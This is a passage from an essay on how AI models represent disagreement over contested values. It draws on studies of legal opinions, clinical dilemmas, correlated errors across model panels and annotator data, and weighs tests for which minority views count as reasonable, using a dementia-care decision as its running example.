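A model might also reveal that a question is contested when it declines to give a firm answer. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people with legal training read 220 opinions from 110 US Supreme Court cases and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it put the text of a law ahead of its purpose. They could choose one of two opposing positions or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then answered the same questions.

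Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the three people split two to one than when they all agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. The task made it easier for the models' doubts to track human disagreement, because the models were interpreting someone else's text and the researchers offered "hard to say" as an answer. A three-way split also means that one person had chosen "hard to say", so some of those opinions may have contained little evidence. The result doesn't show that models detect when their own advice depends on disputed values.

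Zheng and colleagues also asked the models to predict how an unnamed justice had answered the main legal question in a case. Without information about the justice, the models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time, probably because they had memorized the outcome. When the researchers added a profile based on the justice's earlier opinions, the models predicted dissenters' answers correctly 41% of the time, up from 9%. A model that can give the majority's answer may still need a description of a particular dissenter to predict where that person would differ.

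### What the clinical dilemmas measured

When models had to recommend a treatment in the clinical dilemmas from Chandak and colleagues, the variation in a model's answers did not track how evenly the physicians split. The correlation between the two averaged −0.005, where 0 means no relationship.

The models' explanations looked more balanced than their recommendations. Coverage scores averaged 0.86, but scores for emphasis, meaning how much of an explanation discussed the values favouring each option, averaged only 0.61.

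Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may spend more words on the values behind the option they recommend. But a single mention of a value earns full marks for coverage and not necessarily for emphasis, so the emphasis score could never have been higher than the coverage score. The gap between the two scores alone doesn't prove that the models neglected the values behind the options they didn't recommend.

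The researchers had labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated four values: respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoidance of harm, and justice. From those labels and the models' choices, they estimated each model's priorities with this equation:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄

Each Δ measures how much better or worse option 1 serves one of the four values than option 2 does. Each *w* is the weight that best explains the model's choices across all 50 cases. When the weights are scaled to add up to 100%, the physicians as a group gave 44% to the patient's wishes, while four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave them between 6% and 13%.

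If those priorities carried over to the care-home question, each of the four models would tend to give the mother's wish less weight than the physicians did. The exact shares are uncertain, because only six of the 12 models kept the same top value when other physicians relabelled the options. The ranking of models by how closely they resembled the physicians was more stable.

### Polling several models

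Asking models from different companies brings in more varied priorities. In the clinical study, the 12 models varied about as much as the physicians did, with no significant difference between the groups. But the variation among models comes from how companies trained them, and nobody chose those companies to represent patients or families. The daughter also usually consults only one assistant, so she doesn't see this variety.

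Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies language problems, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters the models were worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

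Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of problems, *r* was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.18 independent voters. By a similar estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent voters of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed.

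Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that another panel of ten models was equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two models in that panel differed only in the random starting point of their training, and their errors were more similar than those of the average pair of different models.

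These correlations make dissent rarer. Suppose a panel of nine models forms two blocs that each always vote together. If each bloc has a 90% chance of favouring care at home, the panel will split only 18% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same odds would split 61% of the time. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

Kohli's problems had checkable answers, so the shared errors may not extend to questions about values. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares five models with human annotators on ethical judgments. It finds that the models matched the human majority's verdict 80–89% of the time, but the leading models agreed with one another about the reasons much more than they agreed with people. The overlap with people was lowest for principles of duty, at 0.235 on a scale where 1 means that models and people chose exactly the same principles.

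Combining models helps somewhat. In the Reddit experiment, a panel of models matched human verdicts better than any single model did, but it was still off by about 30 percentage points on the most divided dilemmas.

### Asking the public, experts and data labellers

Surveys record which answers the public chooses from a list, and large collections of survey data already exist. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses one with 2,088 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. The collection shows how people in different countries divided on subjects such as religion and social norms. However, multiple-choice answers come without reasons, and many respondents have never cared for a parent with dementia.

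An average can also hide who disagrees with whom. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still match the overall figure of 50%. Suppose the groups were older people and family carers, and the option was to put the parent's wish first. An assistant that told the daughter "people are evenly divided" would be accurate, but she would not learn that people in her mother's position mostly disagree with people in hers.

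Survey results can't settle what balance requires either. Stray and colleagues note that researchers often compare models' opinions with the public's, although nobody argues that the spread of public opinion is itself neutral.

Experts can show where disagreement remains among people who know the facts. Their time is scarce, which limits the size of panels. Each physician in the clinical study spent about an hour on it without pay. Experts may also share a professional outlook. For example, a nurse who mostly meets families after a fall or a fire may overestimate how often care at home goes wrong. Expertise in dementia also doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much the mother's wish should count. Experts can disagree about which values are at stake, too. When pairs of physicians labelled the options in the clinical dilemmas, they agreed only 59% of the time.

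AI companies already collect another record of disagreement from the people they pay to label examples and compare responses, but much of it is lost before training. If three people prefer advice to stay at home and two prefer advice to move, using the majority vote trains the model as if all five had agreed. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for development choices that suppress relevant disagreement without good reason. It links such choices to systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic, and to others that failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

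Companies could keep the minority labels at little cost. But the labels record only the views of the people a company hired, and some differences between labels come from carelessness or unclear instructions. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that developers should ask for people's reasons as well as their choices. They also warn that the experience of belonging to a marginalised group can produce insight but does not guarantee it. Hiring one older person as a labeller would not capture how older people think about care homes.

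Information from people lets an assistant tell the daughter whose view it is reporting. If the developer had asked 100 nurses and 30 had favoured moving her mother, the assistant could write:

> I would keep her at home for now. The developer put a case like yours to 100 dementia nurses, and 30 advised moving soon, mostly because of the strain on relatives.

Without such evidence, it could offer an argument and make no claim about who accepts it:

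> I would keep her at home for now. The best argument against this is the strain on you, though I don't know how many people would put that first.

A researcher could check the first reply against the nurses' answers. The daughter can judge the argument in the second reply for herself, without a survey. The phrase "some people would advise" is worse than either, because it suggests that the assistant knows of such people but gives her no way to check.

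### Which views count as reasonable

A view can have real supporters and still be unreasonable. Rawls explained how careful people can come to disagree, but a developer needs a test for particular views. Popularity is the easiest to measure, but it would have been a poor guide in 1958, when a Gallup poll found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. An assistant that included only views with at least 20% support would have omitted approval of these marriages and treated a widespread prejudice as the only reasonable view.

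Relying on expert support excludes some popular mistakes about facts, but experts' values can change. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of the American doctors who replied preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. A developer who relied on expert support in 1961 could have dismissed the view that doctors should tell patients the truth.

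A test of argument quality would have given that view a better chance. But it favours people who argue well, and a model can argue well for almost anything. Suppose the brother says only that a son doesn't send his mother to live among strangers. Many thoughtful people feel bound by a duty like this and could say little more in its defence. A model grading the arguments might give his a low mark, especially since the principles that models and people recognise overlap least on duty.

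A developer could also exclude any view if acting on it would violate someone's basic rights. This test clearly rules out hiding sleeping tablets in the mother's tea. It is harder to apply to "move her soon", the minority view that the assistant has been offering the daughter. If the mother understands the risks and refuses to go, moving her anyway may violate her right to decide where she lives. The view passes if it means persuading her, but probably not if it means overruling her, so the assistant has to say which it means. The test is even harder to apply if she lives in a block of flats, because leaving the gas on endangers her neighbours, who have rights too.

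The tests fail in different cases, so a developer could combine them. It could first exclude recommendations that violate basic rights, then look for evidence that members of the public or experts hold the remaining views. A view with little support could still qualify if reviewers who reject it find its reasons serious. Under that rule, the case for honesty with cancer patients might have qualified in 1961. Because no judge has signed the dissent, the developer is accountable for it and should publish its threshold and explain how it chose the reviewers.
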